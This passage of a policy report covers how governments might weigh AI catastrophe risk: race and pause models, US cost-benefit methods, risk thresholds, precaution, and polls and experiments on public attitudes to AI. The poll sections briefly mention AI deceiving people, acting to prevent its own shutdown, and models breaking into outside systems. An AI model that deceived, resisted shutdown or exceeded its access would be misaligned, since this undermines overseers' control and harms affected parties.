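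One-sided rules can still backfire in this model. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly in the final stretch, when AI is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up at a high level of capability, and global risk rises even though the leader's own risk falls. Slowing the follower's research or its access to the leader's discoveries widens the lead and gives the leader more time.

A joint pause benefits both countries if each can detect cheating in time to respond. This gets harder as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that secretly restarts can reach the frontier sooner. In Gan's example, both sides benefit from keeping an agreement until about month 19. Joint safety research extends this to month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 32. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. These figures don't account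 for the military secrets that inspections might expose. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or far more joint safety work than the example assumes.

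## How government appraisal methods treat catastrophic risk

Officials have weighed money against deaths for decades when writing rules for roads, drugs and power stations. In the United States, which has an unusually formal system, an agency must submit a regulatory impact analysis for any "economically significant" rule. According to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* guide, a rule generally qualifies if its benefits, costs or transfers reach $100 million in any one year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4.

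### Putting a price on a disaster

Agencies assign a dollar value to deaths using the value of a statistical life, which Jones borrowed for his models. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure applies to small changes in risk and does not measure how much money a particular person would accept to die.

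Agencies also discount, counting later costs and benefits for less than immediate ones. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 3%, preventing $200 billion of damage in 30 years is worth $82 billion today, but at 7% it is worth only $26 billion. In November 2023 Biden's budget office lowered the main rate to 2%, which raises the figure to $110 billion. Its draft had proposed 1.7%, and the economist Kip Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, recommended a higher rate.

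The revision lasted little more than a year. On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (*Executive Order 14192*, 2025). OMB did so on February 12, and the White House list of its memoranda, which runs to June 2026, shows no later replacement. The change in discount rates may matter less for AI than for climate policy, because the harm from a disaster five years away is discounted by only 14% at a 3% rate and 29% at 7%.

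Another part of the same order, which could matter more, requires an agency to identify at least ten old rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing costs. The offset depends only on costs, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe would need the same offset as a useless rule that cost the same. Trump exempted rules on military, national security and homeland security functions, which gives an agency a reason to present an AI safety rule as a security measure.

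### How likely must a disaster be?

The probability of a catastrophe is the hardest number to estimate. Cass Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar who ran OMB's regulatory review office under Barack Obama, describes rules whose costs and benefits both span a wide range, with no way to tell which part of the range is likely. For such cases, he recommends break-even analysis, in which the analyst calculates how likely a disaster would have to be for the rule's benefits to justify its costs. Officials then judge whether the actual probability is higher or lower.

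If a rule costs *C* a year and removes a share *e* of the yearly chance of a disaster that would cause a loss *L*, the break-even chance is

*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*).

A hypothetical rule requires outside testing of every frontier model before release. Testing and delay cost $2 billion a year, and the rule halves the chance of a disaster. Pricing each death at $10 million gives the following results.

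| Deaths | Other damage | Total loss | Chance per year at which the rule pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Never, unless there are 2.7 such disasters a year |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | $200 billion | 2% |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $20 trillion | 1 in 5,000 |
| All 340 million Americans | Not counted | $3,400 trillion | About 1 in 850,000 |

The total in the last row is far more than the country owns because it multiplies a price for small risks by the whole population. That price still suits this rule, which costs each American about $6 a year and, at the break-even point, cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 1.7 million. Agencies make the same trade when they decide on road safety.

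The result is much more sensitive to how well testing works. If the rule removed 1% of the danger instead of half, every break-even chance would be 50 times higher. The rule would then break even only if the disaster that kills a million people had at least a 1% chance of happening each year. Nobody has measured how much danger pre-release testing removes, so an appraisal should show results for several assumed values.

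Break-even analysis helps most when all credible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point. When they fall on both sides, someone has to decide, and Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) treats the final decision as a value judgement for the president and the president's appointees, which analysts can inform but not replace. OMB likewise recommends break-even figures as one aid among several, while Sunstein would use them to decide most cases in which agencies cannot fully quantify costs and benefits.

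*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that, on plausible estimates of the risks, many measures against catastrophe pass a standard cost-benefit test, even one that puts no value on future generations. If that is right, governments neglect such measures because they seldom apply the test, not because the test is flawed.

### What appraisals of AI laws have counted

The EU's AI Act has had the fullest official appraisal of any AI law. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The upper figure equals about 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and checking compliance could add another 2–5%. The summary does not quantify the benefits, which it lists as lower risks to safety and fundamental rights, more legal certainty for developers and more trust among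 customers.

Catastrophic harm does not appear in the summary of the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. In the full assessment, the Commission discusses bans on manipulative systems and on social scoring by public authorities, along with limits on face recognition in public places. Lawmakers added the Act's duties on systemic risk during later negotiations, so the 2021 cost estimate does not cover them.

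The debate focused on compliance costs, while the benefits remained unquantified. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the Commission's cost study, replied that only a company without a quality management system would have to pay for a new one, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left this cost out of their estimate because most AI companies already had such systems. A break-even figure would have been easy to add. At $10 million a life, the rules would have to prevent roughly 60 deaths to cover the Commission's upper estimate of compliance costs.

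In the United States, the main federal texts on frontier AI have not needed a full A-4 analysis, because a president's order is not an agency regulation and both the June 2026 review and the White House Accord are voluntary. The texts describe grave dangers in words rather than numbers. California's SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be, but gives neither a probability nor a value to weigh against the cost of compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advises on where to set thresholds for regulation and is not a cost-benefit appraisal. British ministers postponed their frontier AI bill in 2025, so officials had no text to appraise.

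### Fixing the limit in advance

A government can also decide how much risk is acceptable before it looks at the benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, did this in 1986, after publishing a first version in 1983 and evaluating it. Its safety goals include two numerical objectives:

- for an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents;
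- for the population near a plant, the risk of a fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first objective allowed about 5 in 10 million. The NRC says the goals, which were not a regulation, mainly shaped its guidelines for deciding whether to require safety improvements at existing plants.

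An AI system that can act over the internet could affect anyone, so the 0.1% rule, if applied to AI, would have to cover the whole population. Its limit of 5 in 10 million a year would allow an average of 170 deaths a year among 340 million people. For extinction, the rule would cap the risk at 1 in 2 million a year, 4,000 times stricter than the 0.2% limit in the example of the invented country. Yet it would also permit a disaster every six years that killed 1,000 people. The NRC's objectives limit the risk to each individual, but a limit for AI would also have to become stricter as the number of deaths in a single event rises.

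How far it should fall is disputed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent examined fears that a particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth. He discussed risk limits as low as one in a million billion a year. He accepted that this would be too strict under some cost-benefit calculations, because the experiments might lead to very valuable discoveries. But he pointed out that such calculations can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

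### Could AI have a risk limit?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the main proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds refer directly to harm, which is their advantage over capability thresholds. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to choose their capability thresholds, and then to base most decisions on capabilities, which testers can measure.

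Some think regulators should eventually set the limits on catastrophic AI risk, but at present companies mostly set their own, in frameworks that followed the safety commitments 16 developers signed at the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one policy under which the developer would stop work on a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and could not be made safe. Below that level, the developer weighs risks against benefits. The word "uniquely" matters because a model that only matched a dangerous rival might not meet the test, and the developer could then continue work on it. Giving an American regulator the power to enforce a stricter limit would almost certainly require a new law from Congress.

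It would also need measurements that barely exist. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes building estimates with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance each year that criminals try to use a model against a power grid, a 2% chance that an attempt succeeds and a 10% chance that a success causes a long blackout, so the yearly risk of such a blackout is 0.1%. A regulator can then ask for evidence on each link and see which one a safeguard changes. The reliability of the result still depends on the weakest estimate, and the 2% would have to come from expert judgement until there were data from many real attacks.

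Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, instead of estimating total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect. If a rule lets each release add up to 10% to the risk of the one before, 20 releases could raise the risk almost sevenfold without breaking the rule. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but companies haven't agreed on one.

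Capability thresholds are incomplete too, because they leave out much of the setting in which people use a model, including who might want to attack and how good the defences are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that any threshold built on a measurable quantity draws attention to what people can measure, even when some of the risk lies elsewhere.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle can justify a restriction without any estimate of how likely the harm is. Sunstein objects that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. A ban on training larger models might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also delay a vaccine against a natural one. If a possible grave harm is enough to rule out a choice, regulators may neither impose the ban nor refuse it, and they can apply the principle only by ignoring one of the two risks.

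Opponents of AI regulation have used this line of thought. The law professor John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because rules would hold back progress that would bring extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that Sunstein does not go nearly that far. Where a harm could be catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety and requires less evidence that the danger is real. He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve their ends. This cost-effectiveness test compares ways of reaching a given level of protection but does not measure whether that protection is worth its cost.

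Sunstein's narrower principle avoids paralysis when only one option could end in catastrophe, because the regulator can reject that option if the resulting losses are bearable. AI is a harder case if advanced systems might also prevent a catastrophe. The worst outcome is then equally bad with or without them, so the regulator has to compare probabilities. The principle also does not specify how large the safety margin should be, so it cannot replace a numerical limit.

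### Where unquantified disasters drop out

An ordinary cost-benefit total leaves out any disaster that has not been quantified, so a decision-maker who reads only the total will miss it. A draft of the 2003 circular warned agencies not to use unquantifiable effects as "trump cards" when the measured benefits strongly favoured another option. In its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Center for Effective Government objected that agencies would have to put a monetary value on any effect they wanted counted. The final text, now in force again, recommends break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. This method can account for a disaster only if an official identifies it and is willing to judge its probability. LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, cites evidence that people often underestimate rare, severe events. It asked OMB to widen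 the analysis to include catastrophic and existential risks.

When estimators check a system against a risk limit, they count only the disasters on their list. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 3 million a year, the system meets the limit of 1 in 2 million even if the largest danger is one that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this inability to list the possible catastrophes as the central weakness of current risk analysis. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, including what might have prevented each disaster, while an independent group estimates probabilities and damage as an insurer would. They concede that the deepest uncertainty would remain.

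Precaution most reliably takes unquantified disasters into account, but the unquantified harms of delay deserve equal attention. Climate planners address a similar problem with robust decision-making, testing each option against many possible futures to find one that performs acceptably in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues report that it is largely untested whether such techniques suit frontier AI.

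## What surveys find the public wants

Cost-benefit analysis leaves the final choice between growth and safety to politicians, who have to consider what voters will accept. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI.

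### The goals Americans rate highest

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Federal documents since January 2025 nearly reverse this order, putting dominance over rivals first and mentioning workers only sometimes.

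The center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high ratings to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about growth and about competing with other countries, and Democrats more about the environment.

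Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them extremely important. Their answers give a rough ranking of the goals but do not show how much of one goal people would give up for another. About 80% rated human control highly and about 50% rated innovation highly, so at least 30% rated both highly, and the poll did not ask them which of the two they would give up.

People can also mean different things by "human control." A truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders thought of the film *Terminator*. Others may simply want a person to decide on their mortgage. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that survey respondents were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use as a tool. People worried about a *Terminator* scenario and people worried about their mortgage could give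 AP-NORC the same answer while wanting quite different laws.

### Too fast, pause or ban

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

Other pollsters got nearly the same result earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were not sure. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* found 65% at the end of May, though a similar question three weeks earlier had found 71%. The figure therefore hardly changed between February and September, although AI companies disclosed during that time that their models had broken into outside systems.

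However, small changes in a question can affect the results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. In March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but people can be surprised by progress and still welcome it.

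People who think AI is moving too fast may also disagree about the remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Groups concerned with advanced AI ran two surveys about specific remedies.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, paid for a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster Bryson Gillette, shows that respondents first read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme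 risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% then said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it (30% said never). Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11. Respondents chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute had called a pause.

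| Opinion or proposal | What respondents could choose instead | Poll | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is developing "too fast" | About right, or too slow | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Nothing; they rated it separately | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 73% |
| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Nothing; they rated it separately | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 64% |
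| A ban on more powerful systems until they are proven safe | No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Disagreeing | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |

Support for almost the same halt to development falls from 64% to 21% when people can choose mandatory standards instead. Most of the ban's supporters seem to want protection and accept a ban when no other option provides it. The standards option was attractive because it promised guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. It also beat having no regulation by 78% to 8%. Campaigners for and against a ban could both truthfully report that most voters agree with them, depending on which question they cite.

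The 82% result is the hardest to turn into policy. Respondents tend to agree with survey statements, and disagreeing with this one could feel like endorsing uncontrollable AI. The statement also doesn't define what would count as showing control, so one person may have in mind a month of testing and another a mathematical proof. Only the proof would delay the technology for years.

When people rate policies separately, they can support opposite ones. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An even larger share supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both.

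More neutral wording lowers support for a pause, but not by much. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's less neutral versions of the question had found 58–61% in favour.

### Fear of extinction

Measures of how many people fear extinction vary much more. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. In an earlier YouGov survey, which the Future of Life Institute cites, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. In the institute's own survey, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

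These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would reject the claim that everyone will die, but might well be concerned and think the risk a good reason to hold back. Most Americans appear not to expect AI to kill everyone, but many appear to want the government to act on the possibility anyway. That position would be reasonable under the economic models, since in several of them a risk of a few per cent is enough to make a gamble not worth taking.

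### Safety and leadership at once

Many people want the United States to be careful and also to stay ahead. Between June 22 and 28, 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). It found that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The share giving one of the top two answers was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 or over and 26% among those under 30.

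The administration justifies light rules partly by the need to protect an American lead in AI, but few Americans believe the United States is ahead. In the same survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was, and a third were not sure.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 59% of respondents considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 64% wanted it delayed until it is safe or never built. At least 23% must have held both views. These views are consistent if respondents want safe AI to arrive in America first, but they give no guidance if the safe route is slower. Similarly, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but a delay would postpone those benefits.

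Some pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and the race with China:

- In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports for Fox News.
- In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when the question warned that the American lead might pass to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
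- In March 2026, Napolitan News (2026) asked which was the bigger risk. Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was the answer for 43%, and strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead was the answer for 33%.

More respondents chose caution in each survey, but the margin ranged from about 60 points in the Fox News question to 10 in the Napolitan one. The Fox News question mentioned a benefit of the careful option but no downside. The Napolitan question described both options as dangerous, which is closer to the choice a government faces.

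None of these questions included quantities. A voter might accept losing six months of the American lead but not ten years, and might give up none of it for a rule that barely reduced the danger. Measuring how people trade one aim for another requires a conjoint experiment, such as the one researchers ran in seven countries.

Americans agree less about working with other governments, which would probably make restraint far more effective, judging by the models of rivalry. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters preferred to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted independence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, where the question on coordination was about setting standards with allies, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed. Export controls on AI were more popular,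 especially among Republicans, 72% of whom supported them. Some voters may reconcile safety with leadership by supporting measures that slow rivals down.

### Opinions that are still moving

Americans' views of AI have become more negative, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports research with Bentley University. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Only 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% saw equal amounts of each. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%.

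The 2026 figure for harm is close to the 40% Gallup found in 2023, so opinion improved for two years and then worsened again. Views that can change this much in a year are probably not firm. In Napolitan's polling, the share calling AI programs bad for America also rose by 11 points between July 2025 and March 2026.

Support for more regulation has been steadier. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 69% in April 2025. People may be surer that they want some rules than about what AI will do. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults early in the year about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade, 42% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, but 32% expected an equal mix and 9% were not sure.

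The Future of Life Institute argues that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In its survey, 79% of those with high knowledge scores called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. Part of this gap comes from the test, because respondents had to recognise that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown to score well. This gave an advantage to anyone inclined to think AI dangerous. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, however, were more open to unrestricted development than adults overall.

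Polls also disagree about how young people view AI. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among adults under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. Bentley-Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. YouGov also found younger adults more positive.

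The surveys differ in their samples as well as their questions. AP-NORC recruits its panel from randomly chosen households, whereas YouGov and the AI Policy Institute rely on people who volunteer to take online surveys. Young volunteers may be unusually keen on technology or may answer carelessly. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but this may not have removed the problem. A politician who wants to know whether caution appeals to young voters should trust the random samples more.

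### How much AI matters to voters

Almost no Americans name AI as the country's main problem. Each month Gallup asks about 1,000 adults "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. It counts AI under "advancement of computers/technology". In April 2026, 1% of respondents gave an answer in that category, and less than half a per cent did in every other month from January to July (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership.

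In the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share of respondents naming AI did not rise above 1% through September. That month's interviews began on September 1, four weeks before the White House Accord, so the table cannot show whether the Accord made voters care more about AI.

Gallup's categories could undercount worry about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment". But only 1–3% gave that answer each month from January to July, so any such undercount is small. Most of the 79% who expect AI to reduce jobs evidently do not yet see this as the country's most urgent problem.

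Few voters choose AI as the top issue even when a survey lists it as an option. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts said AI should be the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll for Bores's organisation, which had reason to hope it would rank higher.

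AI looks far more important when surveys ask about it alone. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question did not ask voters to weigh AI against healthcare or prices, and some may have been responding mainly to "job protection". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this forecast doesn't show whether AI would affect their own votes.

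Congressional staff appear to have noticed that voters rank AI low among their concerns. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A member of Congress who relied on such advice would see little electoral risk in ignoring the large majorities who support AI rules.

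Voters who do care about AI also lack an obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In July, 51% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In an April Fox News (2026) poll, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, but voters look far less committed when pollsters offer "neither" as an answer.

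Local effects may influence votes more than AI in general does. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Americans, and 52% of Republicans, opposed building a data centre in their community. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if its AI systems had to meet safety standards and the rules included job protections such as retraining. A voter angry about a new data centre might tell Gallup that the problem is the cost of living or poor leadership, and the poll would then miss AI's influence on that vote.

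### Opinion outside the United States

AI is not the top public concern in other countries either. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's main problem. The survey predates the AI incidents of 2026 and measures which problems people find most urgent, not which goals they would set for AI.

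Chinese opinion is especially hard to measure. Respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the State Council has told every province to spread, so enthusiasm in a poll could partly reflect caution. Outsiders therefore have little reliable evidence on whether the Chinese public would accept slower growth in return for the human control that Xi has promised.

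## What experiments on citizens and legislators show

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole proposals, so they cannot call every goal important, as they can in most polls. The features of the proposals vary at random, so if proposals with a certain feature win more often, that feature must be the cause.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

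- its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI";
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

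Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Some pairs of proposals shared a purpose, but when the purposes differed, the figures imply that respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Respondents slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three fields.

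The preference for safety was also fairly mild. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen influenced them a little over half as much as its purpose did. This suggests that many people had only a weak preference, though it doesn't bias the result, because safety appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed gave similar answers, with slightly stronger preferences.

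The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The Indian estimate is imprecise because the survey firm weighted its sample to match the population, and some Indian respondents counted 17 times as much as the average one. Without weights, the preference is statistically significant in both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries at an earlier stage of development may care more about growth from technology. Official enthusiasm for AI may also have made Chinese respondents cautious in their answers, although they supported AI regulation in general more than respondents anywhere else, scoring it 5.6 out of 7.

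Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The models of rivalry suggest that restraint works best when it binds both countries, but neither public clearly preferred the international rules that could do this.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If this gap is real, officials who judge public opinion by talking to people like themselves will underestimate the demand for safety. However, the comparison was not planned in advance, and some of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because India and China had the largest shares of high-income respondents.

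None of the tasks mentioned extinction or superintelligence, so someone who chose "safety" for AI at work may have been thinking of unfair dismissal. The proposals also listed no drawbacks, so the 12 points do not measure how much growth people would give up to be safer.

A conjoint experiment could measure how much growth people want in return for risk by varying both across proposals. Suppose an extra percentage point of growth made people 4 points more likely to choose a proposal, and an extra 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe made them 8 points less likely. People would then want two extra points of growth to accept that risk, and a government could compare that figure with the economic models. The figure might be unstable, though, because people find small probabilities hard to judge and could react differently to "0.1%" and "1 in 1,000".

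### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Participants read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a single style, so that only their content would differ.

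The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risk, compared with people who read nothing. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no figure for that measure.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
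| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur a month later. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

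Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, this is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make individuals care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, while a legislative committee that spends a day on one has a day less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show whether extinction warnings affect funding, institutional agendas or the attention of regulators.

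### Messages about jobs, catastrophe and China

Campaigners want to know which arguments would make people demand action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 that tested economic arguments on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined them. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

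| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

In the control group, 64% already wanted intervention, so even the strongest message added only about a tenth to the existing support.

Battiston and colleagues then offered people a chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would, but only about 3% of the sample did. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement cut the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points. The balanced statement therefore made people less willing to act even though it increased their support for intervention, which gives a politician little reason to raise the subject.

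In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the economists Bottan and Preuss (2026) have registered a related trial with 1,500 planned participants. Some will watch a video on how technology replaces workers, and others will watch one on how it helps them. They will then answer questions about AI regulation. Bottan and Preuss have not posted results.

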